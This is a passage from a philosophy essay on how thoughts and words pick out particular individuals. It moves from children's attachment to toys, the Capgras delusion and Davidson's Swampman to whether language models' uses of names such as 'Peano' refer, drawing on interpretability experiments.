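Still, both replies concern whether there is a predator and where it is, not which predator it is. In a hunt, though, selection might favour staying with one individual even when any other would do. Suppose a large fish is chasing a shoal of small ones that are all equally good to eat. If it changes its target every few seconds, it will tire before it catches anything, so selection could favour a mechanism that stays with whichever fish it first picked out. That benefit would explain why the hunter has the mechanism, and the hunter's causal contact with a particular fish would explain why the mechanism is following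 that one.

### Whether constancies are enough

Adams and Maher, who draw on the philosopher John Haugeland, agree with Burge that accuracy differs from usefulness, but deny that constancies suffice for accuracy. Their first argument uses shivering, which Burge would not count as a representation. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can go wrong by occurring when the body is warm. A constancy mechanism indicates something outside the body, but Adams and Maher see no reason why the distance of what is indicated should turn a mere response into a representation. Burge compares the difference to that between appearance and reality, but they reply that the image on the retina is just as real as the table.

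Adams and Maher also argue that a state is accurate or inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can change its behaviour in response to its errors. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window is subject to a standard but can do nothing to meet it. Constancy mechanisms are similar, because they keep making predictable errors about things such as size and cannot correct themselves. A larger system might be able to correct its errors. Their example is vervet monkeys, which may teach their young to give correct alarm calls by punishing false ones, though the evidence for this is uncertain.

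This requirement seems too strong if it applies to each mechanism separately, but Adams and Maher require only that the whole animal or group be capable of correction. Even that is hard to meet in the tracking task. A student who has switched to the wrong cross can't discover this by looking at it more closely, because it looks exactly like the right one. She can learn of her mistake only from someone who watched the right cross throughout, or from a record of where it went.

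## Exact copies of a toy and of a person

In the tracking task, an experimenter decided which of the identical crosses were the right ones. A child with a favourite blanket decides for herself which blanket is the right one, and she may refuse another from the same shop. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom examined whether such a child would accept a copy she believed to be perfect.

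### A machine that copies toys

Parents brought children aged three to six to the laboratory with an object from home. Some children brought an attachment object, usually a soft toy or a blanket. According to Maqio's *A Child's Attachment to a Favourite Toy*, an object counted as an attachment object only if the child slept with it regularly and had owned it for at least a third of their life. The other children brought a toy they liked.

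The children then saw a "copying machine", which was really a conjuror's cabinet made of two boxes. An experimenter put a green block in one box, shut the doors and worked the controls. When the doors opened, each box contained a block, because an accomplice behind a screen had added the second one. The experimenter offered to copy the child's own object, then asked which one the child would rather have, the original or the copy.

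Children who had brought an ordinary toy tended to choose the copy. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, suggest that these children liked its novelty. Children with an attachment object mostly wanted the original. Nathalia Gjersoe, who helped run the studies, told The Psychologist that the most common response to the idea of taking home a copy was "horror", and that a few obedient children agreed and then burst into tears.

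The exact figures come from popular accounts. According to Maqio, 22 children had attachment objects. Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017) reports that four would not let the machine copy their object and that 13 of the other 18 rejected the copy. Together, 17 of the 22 children (77%) refused either the copying or the copy. However, accounts conflict on how many refused the copying. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* says that a quarter of the children did, while Gelman and Echelbarger say that most did. The sample was small whichever account is right, but all of them agree that the children treated attachment objects differently from other toys.

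Gelman and Davidson (2016), in *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, found a related preference without using a machine. They asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old toy and a more attractive new one of the same type. The children preferred the old toy only when it was their own, and they did not expect the researcher to share their preference. The study does not replicate Hood and Bloom's copying experiment, because the old toys were visibly worn and a child may love the worn patches, which Hood and Bloom's machine was supposed to copy too.

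### A wife who looks right

Adults can also reject an apparent duplicate, sometimes when there isn't one. Someone with the Capgras delusion believes that a lookalike has replaced a person close to them, often a spouse or parent. A man may say that the woman in his kitchen looks and sounds exactly like his wife, but insist that she is somebody else. The French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras and his colleague Jean Reboul-Lachaux described a case in 1923. The delusion occurs in schizophrenia and dementia, and after some brain injuries.

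To explain the Capgras delusion, the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested in 1990 that patients can still tell whose face a familiar face looks like, but lack the normal emotional response to it. That response makes the skin sweat slightly, so researchers can measure it. In 1997 Ellis, Young and their colleagues tested five patients and found that their skin responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Some people who can't recognise faces show the opposite pattern, since their skin responds to familiar faces that they say they have never seen.

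A missing response can't be the whole explanation, because some people with frontal lobe damage also lack it but don't believe in impostors. Many researchers therefore think Capgras patients have a second impairment, which stops them from rejecting an implausible belief.

Whatever its cause, the delusion shows that judging who someone is differs from judging what they look like. If the man's thought of his wife were only a thought of someone with a certain face and voice, the woman in the kitchen would fit it, and he could not coherently think that she looked exactly like his wife but was not her. The evidence is imperfect because some patients point to small differences, such as something odd about the eyes. But they probably look for differences because they already suspect an impostor.

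A purpose-only theorist might suggest that the man thinks of his wife as whoever gives him a certain warm feeling, and that the woman in the kitchen no longer does. The missing feeling may well explain why he thinks she is an impostor. But if his thought were about whoever gives him that feeling, he would be right that the woman in the kitchen is not that person. He is deluded because his thought is about the woman he married, and she is the woman in the kitchen.

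### History as one more thing to want

The children and the Capgras patients show that some desires are not satisfied by an equivalent. It is harder to show that these desires have singular content, because the children may not have believed that the copy was equivalent. Hood and Bloom's explanation is that children think their toy has an "essence", an invisible property that a machine can't copy. If this essence is just being that very toy, the explanation only renames what we wanted to understand. If it is more like something left in the toy by its past, then another toy could have it too, and the child might want any toy that did.

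Some evidence suggests that children think they leave a residue of themselves on their favourite objects. Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment in which children were more willing to lend a favourite object to a bad character if it was thoroughly cleaned first, apparently because the cleaning removed that residue.

In Hood and Bloom's second experiment, the machine copied a metal goblet. Six-year-olds who were told that the goblet was special because of its precious metal thought the copy was worth as much as the original. Those who were told that it had belonged to the Queen valued the original more, so they cared about its history. But they would presumably have valued another of the Queen's goblets just as much, as someone who wants a moon rock will accept any piece of the moon. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* reports that American and Indian respondents both valued an original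 moon rock above an identical duplicate, but only the Americans reliably valued a celebrity's original sweater above its duplicate.

A purpose-only theorist can therefore treat history as one more property that people want. Perhaps the child wants a toy that is soft, is grey, and has slept beside her every night, and the copy lacks the last of these. Her choice would then be no harder to explain than that of a customer who wants a silver spoon and turns down a steel one. *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* suggests that children weigh history against other properties. They thought an object made of cheap materials was as valuable as a similar one made of expensive materials if a famously good person had owned the cheap one.

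Young children take an interest in an object's history. In another experiment that Gelman and Echelbarger describe, a researcher put two identical discs on a turntable, told a child which one belonged to the child, and pretended to mark its underside with a pencil. The researcher then covered the discs, spun the turntable, and uncovered the discs again. Children as young as three searched for the mark. They apparently thought that one of the discs was still theirs, although they couldn't see which.

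This is a good reply, and it also works for the woman who wants the key her late husband cut. But "her late husband" and "slept beside her" refer to a particular man and a particular child. We need to ask whether a history can single out one object without already being about particular people or things.

### A second Bristol

The University of Bristol tells the story of Laurel, a child who lost a toy called Mouse. Nobody found it, despite posters in a local park. Someone gave their mother a photograph of Mouse, and she knitted a copy. Laurel was delighted but noticed the difference, and never became as attached to the new mouse.

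Suppose Laurel wanted any toy mouse that had slept every night beside a girl named Laurel and then gone missing in Bristol. In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson considered the possibility that some distant region of the universe exactly repeats our own. That region would contain a second Bristol, where a second Laurel had lost a second Mouse. However long we made the description of Mouse's history, it would fit both toys if we used only general terms. But if the second Mouse turned up on our Laurel's pillow, it would not be the toy she lost.

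Strawson replied that we can identify things by relating them to something we can pick out here and now, not just by general descriptions. Laurel can want "the mouse that slept beside *me* and that I lost in *this* park." Her double could use the same words, but would be asking for a different mouse.

A purpose-only theorist may be able to accept this answer. Success is always success for some agent, and a cat's hunger is satisfied when that cat eats, without the cat having to describe itself. So perhaps the theory can account for "me" without adding anything, and can use it to pick out the toy that lay beside me as I slept.

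This would still not explain why Laurel wants the toy with that past, and not just any toy that would comfort her in the same way. Gelman and Echelbarger quote a parenting website that advises parents to buy an identical spare and switch the two from time to time, so that they smell and feel alike. Both toys will then comfort the child equally well. Like the ewe that took two lambs for one, she has a single concept for two things. She is surely wrong to think that the toy in her arms tonight is the only one she has ever slept with, even though this mistake has never disturbed her sleep.

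The theorist could say that she would reject the spare if she knew about it. But she would have to learn that the spare is not the toy she first had, and, as with Jones and his aunt, we would still have to explain what makes that thought about one toy and not the other. By then the description "the one I slept with" also fits both toys, so we would need some other part of her history to explain which one she is thinking about.

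### Two steel balls

The philosopher Gareth Evans described a more extreme case in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A man sees a steel ball one day and an identical-looking one on another day. He later loses all memory of one of these occasions. Years afterwards he remembers a shiny steel ball and wonders what became of it, but he has no idea when he saw it. The description "the ball I once saw" doesn't single out either ball, because he saw both.

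On a causal theory, he is thinking about the ball that his memory comes from. The other ball left no trace in his memory, so he is not thinking about it. Evans called this the photograph model. A photograph of an identical twin is of the twin who stood in front of the camera, even if no one can tell from the picture which twin that was.

Evans rejected the causal theory. He defended a principle he found in Bertrand Russell, that we can't think about an object unless we know *which* object we are thinking about. He took this to mean that we must be able to distinguish the object from everything else. We might be able to because we can see it now, would recognise it if we met it again, or know something true of it alone. Evans accepted that the man's memory carries information from one of the balls, but held that this wasn't enough for the man to think about that ball.

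Someone can meet Evans's demand without being able to tell the object from its copy. The child looking for her disc can't tell the two discs apart, but she knows she means the one the researcher said was hers. The man could also meet the demand by thinking of his ball as "the ball that this memory comes from". But that thought is about memory as well as a ball, and a three-year-old who misses a toy is unlikely to have such thoughts.

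Suppose the man learns from a diary that he saw the first ball on a Monday and the second on a Friday, and from a doctor's letter that he lost his memory of the Monday. He would probably say, "So it was Friday's ball I was wondering about." It seems more natural to say, as the causal theory implies, that he has discovered which ball he was wondering about all along than to say, as Evans's view implies, that he has only now become able to wonder about that particular ball. Evans's demand may be better understood as a condition on knowing what one is thinking about than on thinking about it.

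A purpose-only theorist has a reason to side with Evans, since either ball would satisfy the man equally well if he wanted to hold it again. But siding with him means denying that there was anything for the diary to reveal.

### Copying the thinker

Hood and his colleagues later used a machine that seemed to copy a live hamster. They asked children of five and six which of the original's features the copy shared. According to Scientific American, most thought a physical feature such as a broken tooth was the same in both hamsters, but about half thought the hamsters did not share memories. When the experimenter introduced the original as Dax, about 70% doubted that the machine had copied mental features along with the physical ones.

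These children may have thought that the machine could not copy memories because memories are not physical. But even if a machine copied every particle of a hamster's brain, there would still be reason for doubt, because the new hamster would not have been present at the events it seemed to remember.

Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of this argument in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body dissolves into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This creature, Swampman, leaves the swamp, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. It also seems to recognise Davidson's friends and return their greetings. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise his friends because it had never met them before.

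He went further and doubted that Swampman had any thoughts at all. Swampman makes the sound "house", for example, but never learned the word in circumstances that could have given the sound a meaning. Most of the later debate is about this stronger claim, but the weaker one, about the friends, is more relevant here.

### Replies from the historical theorists

If functions come from a history of selection, Swampman has none, so most teleosemantic theorists must agree with Davidson's stronger claim. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) illustrates their reasoning with a heart attack. Suppose the lightning copies a man just as a clot blocks one of his arteries. Both the man and his copy clutch their chests. The man's heart is failing to do what it is for. But on the historical view, the organ in the copy's chest isn't supposed to do anything, so it can't be failing. Similarly, nothing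 in the copy's head is supposed to be accurate, so nothing there can be true or false.

Many philosophers find this incredible. If Swampman feels in its pocket for a key and opens Davidson's front door, it surely believed the key was there.

Papineau and Millikan answer that they are offering a theory of what beliefs really are, not an analysis of our ordinary concept of belief, so our intuitions about imaginary cases don't refute them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, our everyday ability to recognise water doesn't make us experts on its fundamental nature, and theories like theirs treat belief the same way. Papineau can add that no swampmen exist. If everything in our world that behaves like a believer has a history of selection, beliefs may be states with such a history, even though we can imagine a creature that behaves the same way without one.

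Millikan also argues that kinds such as human beings and hearts are historical. Their members resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors, whereas Swampman resembles us only by accident. On her view it is not a human being, and we have no right to apply to it what we have learned about humans. Neander takes a similar position. Lalor reports that Neander doesn't think Swampman could acquire content by learning, because learning has to start from basic perceptual states, which she holds get their content from evolution. She therefore says that Swampman can only "replica-learn" and acquire "replica-beliefs".

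Lalor thinks these theorists are right to distrust the intuition. Things that look and quack like ducks are nearly always ducks, so we find it hard to take exceptions seriously. This explains why we might be wrong about Swampman, but we still have to decide how much the distinction between beliefs and replica-beliefs matters. If we want to know why Swampman put its hand in its left pocket, a replica-belief about a key explains this as well as a belief would. The historical theorist can reply that Swampman's success remains a coincidence until we find a reason why its states fit the world, and that in our own case our history is the reason.

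Lalor proposes a compromise, on which content needs some real contact with an environment but not a long history of selection. Suppose a fly is bothering the man when the lightning copies him, and another fly is buzzing around the copy. Lalor thinks the copy's states are about nothing at the first instant. But its hand goes on waving only because there is a fly there, and once its eyes are following the fly and it mutters "This darn fly", its states are about the fly. He denies that they would be about anything if something moved the copy from planet to planet too quickly for it to finish perceiving a single insect.

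### Functions without a past

On other theories, Swampman has functions at once, because functions depend on how an organism works now. Bickhard's theory is one, and another is the organisational account that Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009. On these theories, roughly, a part of an organism has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. A heart moves blood around the body, and the body supplies the heart with the oxygen it needs to keep beating. Swampman's heart does the same, so its function is to pump blood. If a clot stops it from pumping, something has gone wrong with Swampman, because Swampman needs that heart to survive.

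Bickhard objects that functions fixed by a creature's history make no difference to what it can do. Swampman and Davidson would differ in their functions, but their behaviour would not reveal this. Historical theorists can accept this, since they also accept that two physical replicas may differ in what their states refer to. Similarly, a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in its history, and the difference matters even if no shopkeeper can detect it.

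If functions depend on present organisation, Swampman can have general contents from its first few minutes. When it is hungry and reaches for a sandwich, Bickhard can say that its state presupposes food, and is false if the sandwich is made of wax. This seems sensible, and it explains why it is so hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts at all. But any edible sandwich would satisfy that presupposition, so it doesn't make the state about this particular sandwich.

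### Davidson's friends

Suppose that one of Davidson's friends, Ann, has an identical twin, Ruth, whom he never met. An hour after the lightning, Swampman goes into town, apparently hoping to have lunch with Ann. It sees Ruth, calls her "Ann" and waves. Ruth is used to this, doesn't bother to correct it, and they have a pleasant lunch.

If Davidson had done this, he would have mistaken Ruth for Ann, because his memories came from Ann. It is much less clear that Swampman has made a mistake. The state behind its greeting fits both twins equally well, and neither of them helped produce it. The organisation of Swampman's body doesn't single out either twin, since lunch with one maintains it as well as lunch with the other.

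Swampman might behave in ways that favour Ann, such as dialling her number before setting out or going to her address. But this behaviour connects it only with whoever answers the telephone or lives in the flat. If Ruth had moved into the flat the night before and taken over the telephone, the same behaviour would lead to Ruth, whereas Davidson's thoughts would still have been about Ann.

People in the town use "Ann" for Ann and not for Ruth, but they also use it for other women, so the name alone doesn't settle whom Swampman means. Which Ann a speaker means usually depends on where he picked up the name or whom he has in mind, and Swampman didn't pick it up from anyone.

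A good fit with the surroundings also doesn't determine which particular person a creature's thoughts are about. Lalor imagines a process that carries a newly formed creature from planet to planet and leaves it on the first one that suits it. The right air, light and language would be enough for the process to leave Swampman on Earth. But Strawson's duplicate region contains a second Ann, on a planet that would suit Swampman equally well.

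The purpose-only theorist has to decide whether Davidson's plan and Swampman's plan would succeed in the same circumstances. If they would, the theory implies that both plans are about the same woman. Since Davidson's plan is about Ann, so is Swampman's, although only a coincidence connects it with her. If instead having lunch with Ruth would fulfill Swampman's plan but not Davidson's, the plans have different success conditions. The two are physically identical and in the same town, so the difference must come from the past, specifically from the fact that only Davidson had met Ann. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes success depend on a causal relation that the theory was meant to do without.

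If Swampman meets Ann first and has lunch with her, it can soon learn the sound of her laugh, look for her the next day and mistake her twin, Ruth, for her. Lalor's account allows for this because Swampman has had contact with Ann. An organisational theorist can add that recognising people is part of how a creature like this keeps itself going. Neander would still call the result replica-learning, but she could agree that whatever Swampman has learned came from Ann, not Ruth.

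The lunch doesn't give Swampman Davidson's past, however. Suppose Swampman seems to remember that Ann lent it an umbrella last winter. Even if this thought is now about Ann, it is false, because she lent the umbrella to Davidson. Swampman can still act on it successfully, because the umbrella is in Davidson's hall and Swampman can return it to her.

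## A language model that uses the name "Peano"

Swampman's use of "Ann" could not inherit a bearer, because Swampman had not picked up the name from anyone. A language model has picked up every name it uses from people's writing, but it has never met any of the people it names.

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each way the text might continue. Its developers train it by having it predict the next few letters throughout a huge collection of writing, and adjusting its internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. The model writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the text. Suppose a model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. If "Peano" refers to nobody, the sentence is neither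 true nor false.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways that sentence might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it to a friend. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he knows almost nothing about him and the one sentence he has read about him was wrong.

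An older theory holds that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Luke's only substantial belief fits Gödel, so the theory implies that his message was about Gödel and was true. Saul Kripke attacked this theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) and proposed a different picture. Someone gives a person a name, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and others pick up the name from those present and pass it on. A later speaker refers to the person at the start of this chain, even if everything she believes about that person is false.

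A defender of the older theory might say that Luke at least believes that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen answer with a variation on one of Kripke's cases. If everyone at the time had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and the names we use had come later, Luke's belief would be false, but he would still be referring to Peano.

Many people doubt that a language model could do the same, because it receives only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained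 only on text is in the same position.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model's training text is more than bare shapes, because people wrote it and their use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Luke can't trace that history either, and would describe it wrongly if he tried, but his word still refers to Peano. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages, most of us would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano, even though he has never seen or touched anything the messages mention.

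If this is right, a language model's lack of contact with Peano doesn't prevent it from referring to him. The ants' pattern fails to refer because the ants don't belong to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a language model belongs to such a community, and they don't claim to have settled it.

### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

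In Kripke's chain, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from, and a program may not meet this condition. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name does not refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may need an intention of this sort, but they think it would have to be very slight. A small child can use names well without any idea of a speech community, and has at most an implicit intention to use them as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention, and they warn against asking more of models than we ask of children.

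Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions and that their words therefore mean nothing. They begin with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most of us would say that Sita's statement was false, so her intention settles which meaning "bat" had, even though nobody present could have guessed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", and finally to all words, since any string of letters could have had a different meaning in another language.

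Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case against the model's having intentions on how it works. It cuts text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and often not whole words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The same kind of program can process proteins or brain scans. They conclude that nothing inside the model marks its vectors as standing for language, let alone for Peano. This argument seems to prove too much, since nothing in a single nerve impulse marks it as coming from a word rather than a doorbell, and yet Sita can still mean something by what she says.

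They also claim that the model gives "bat" the same vector whichever meaning is intended, which is true only of the first step. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that current models repeatedly update a token's representation based on the surrounding text. So "Paris" plays a different role inside the model in a question about capitals than in a sentence about Paris, Texas.

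Their argument from chance is stronger. Sita may choose among several wordings, but all of them express her belief. A model draws at random from likely continuations, which may contradict one another. If we ask it twice who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, it may write "Gödel" the first time and "Peano" the second. This is some reason to doubt that it believes either answer, but not to doubt that the names refer. If a schoolboy tosses a coin to choose between "Gödel" and "Peano" and writes "Peano", his answer is wrong because that name refers to Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the schoolboy intends to use the name as his teachers do. That is fair, but then the argument from chance has added nothing, and the question is again whether a model can have even this minimal intention.

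If models' words are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the words an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and that this pretence often leads to true beliefs. It follows that when a historian complains that a model got Peano wrong, the model has said nothing false, and the only false claim is the one she pretends a competent speaker made.

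Other philosophers disagree about whether the chain reaches the model at all. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* argues that it does, both for names and for kind terms such as "water". As Rhee describes this view, the training text passes reference on to the model through a mechanism that sustains reference. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial and, according to Koch, offers an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its sentences can still be true or false because their reference derives from the intentions behind the model's design.

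### A photocopier and a new name

A word can refer to something even if the thing that printed it has no thoughts. If a photocopier accidentally copies a page of a biography, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. So whether the model's words are about Peano is a separate question from whether anything in the model is about him.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how far language models resemble photocopiers. They call the view that models only pass on what people have written "bibliotechnism". On this view, all reference in a model's output is derivative: it depends on earlier reference by people. An obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before.

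Lederman and Mahowald answer it with a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning, which comes partly from the name and partly from the sentence the program altered. If a program instead picks single words at random and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word may refer, but the sentence as a whole means nothing because nothing about the program connects the words. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model's words are connected because the people who wrote its training text wrote intelligibly. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

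Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. If a community wrote sentences that looked exactly like English but meant something quite different, a model trained on their writing would end up with the same internal numbers and the same output as one trained on ours. This seems correct, but a photocopier would also treat the two communities' pages alike, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meanings. They would say that a copier leaves the text as it was, whereas a model rearranges it. That difference matters for whole sentences, but much less for the name "Peano", which the model reproduces letter for letter.

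Lederman and Mahowald then raise a harder problem for bibliotechnism, the problem of novel reference. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a real historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid, and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that this name refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training text.

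In a second example, even the things named are new. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this, but they expect models to succeed and ask what would follow if models did.

A bibliotechnist could look for some other person who gives the new name its reference. The people who rated the model's answers during training might do so, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could also do the task. The developers might do so by intending the model's words to refer, as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to be temperatures. But if one team built a model to score the probability of sentences and another team built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred. The user doesn't seem essential either, since a random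 process could have produced the same prompt. That leaves the reader, whom Lederman and Mahowald consider the bibliotechnist's best option, though they point out that a reader would understand the same words just as well if the wind had blown them into the sand.

They prefer the simpler explanation that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would explain what it wrote and predict how it would answer further questions. So anyone who gives some credence to theories like Dennett's should take novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

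The inference is reasonable, but the example may show less than it seems to. Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined with Robespierre when the Terror ended. The famous pamphlet about the third estate was by Sieyès, who outlived them all by decades. The text fits Robespierre best, but a reader could work that out from the description alone. Perhaps nothing in the model singled out a particular person, and it merely produced a series of sentences that were likely to follow one another. Then "Marion Starlight" would stand, at most, for whoever fits the story best, and its content would be general.

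We could test this by stopping the model after its first sentence about Starlight and having it finish many times, revealing the name at the end each time. If it always revealed Robespierre, something in the model or in that first sentence had already determined the answer. If it sometimes revealed Saint-Just and gave facts that fit him, it had probably not yet picked anyone, because a player who had chosen Robespierre and kept him in mind would not reveal Saint-Just.

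The picture is a better test of singular content, because the model could draw two identical trees and call one "Zib" and the other "Zob". No description of their shape would tell them apart. If the model kept using the names consistently, its later uses of each name would depend causally on one particular group of characters and not on the other, much as a viewer is causally connected to one of several identical crosses. So a model may be better placed to refer to a tree it has just typed than to Peano, whom it is connected to only through other people's words.

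### What training selects for

Even if "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano, the state that produced it might be only about words. A model trained to predict text has to learn that "Peano" often appears near "axioms", but it may predict text well without anything in it being about the man.

A teleosemantic theorist can appeal to the state's function, which needn't come from evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman would at first have no settled content, but could acquire some by learning from its successes and failures. A trained model already has that kind of history.

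Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this idea to language models. According to Rhee's summary, they hold that an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. The state can carry the information indirectly, through text. Neither direct contact with the world nor relations among words are enough.

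The second condition makes the method of training important. After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, another network learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its scores to adjust the model. Lederman and Mahowald report that in 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière thought the models of the time got their connection with the world essentially from this stage, because human raters hold the model to a standard of truth.

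Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an example that separates the two stages of training. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nearly everyone keeps writing "The capital of Poland is Warsaw." A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it writes "Warsaw", because that is still what people are most likely to write, but a model whose training rewarded correct answers now fails when it writes the same thing. So the two models can give the same answer through the same internal process and still differ in whether they have made a mistake.

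This is an attractive way to connect the model's states to the world, but it depends on what the raters reward. If all of them believed that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, training would favour saying so. We could therefore describe the model's function as giving true answers or as giving answers that raters believe are true. Williams says that feedback selects against false answers *because* they are false. That is right when raters check the facts, but in other cases feedback selects against answers because raters believe they are false. Like the frog's state, which might be about food or only about small dark moving things, the model's state has two candidate contents that usually coincide.

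Raters may never have seen an answer about Peano, so it is unclear which model states acquire a function concerning him in particular. A teleosemantic theorist could borrow Millikan's account of the ewe, which inherits a mechanism for learning to recognise whichever lamb she has just borne. Perhaps feedback similarly gives the model a general function of keeping correct information about whomever a name refers to, and the text about Peano gives one of its states the function of keeping information about him. This would work, but the name's causal history would again pick out the man.

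### Moving Tokyo inside a model

Researchers can also examine and change a model's internal states. The activity of the units in each layer at a given moment is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Williams describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read off the rough location of a landmark or the date of an event from these points. The points for neighbouring places tend to lie close together along certain directions. A model's internal states can therefore match the world in structure, as a map does.

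Similarity between two models does not show what either of them represents. Landau and Keren criticise the suggestion that large models converge on similar internal structures because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They add that, in a later study, much of the reported similarity disappeared once the researchers accounted for larger models having more chance matches.

Like Gładziejewski, Williams requires success to depend on the match. The model's processing must also be sensitive to the relations that make up the structure. An experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2024) is relevant here. When a model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, one layer added a particular vector to the model's activity. The researchers then added this vector while the model was working on other countries. This tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often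 it only made the right city more likely without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it did nothing. So the model seems to use a relation between its states that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether success depends on the match. In two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, they found the directions in the models' activity that tracked latitude and longitude. Then they gave a model a sentence about a city, such as Tokyo, and pushed its activity towards or away from the point for the city's real coordinates. They measured how accurately the model then identified the city's country. The answers got much worse when they pushed the activity away and slightly better when they pushed it closer.

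Williams points out that the models in this study had learned only to predict text, so the right measure of success was an answer's probability, not its truth. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the map of the world with a map of how people use place names. The two differ where people often mention the wrong city. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". We could adjust a model's states to fit the geography in one trial and the word patterns in another, and see which adjustment helped it more.

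Neither experiment shows whether the model's state is about one particular city or about whatever fits a description. Latitude and longitude are a description, like the coordinates in the heating device. When the researchers move the activity for "Tokyo" across the map, we can say either that the model now has a false belief about where Tokyo is, or that its state is now about some other city.

A further test could help to choose between these. Suppose that after the push the model puts Tokyo in Brazil, but still answers correctly when we ask about its emperor's palace, its underground and its Olympic Games. The model would seem to have kept its information about one city together and got one item wrong. If instead all its answers began to suit São Paulo, it would seem to have switched to a different city. We could run the same test with a person, by altering the state that places Peano in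 Italy and checking whether the model still credits him with his axioms.

### One name, many bearers

Information kept together in this way resembles what philosophers call a mental file. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use files to explain how an artificial system could refer to an individual. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a file is about the dominant source of its information, even if much of that information is wrong. A model's file on Peano could contain the claim about incompleteness and still be about Peano, because most of the rest came from him.

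Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information under that name, the model would refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. If no single Muhammad is the main source, it would refer to nobody. The objection would be serious if a model had only one state for each name, but context can change the state. We need an account of how context does this.

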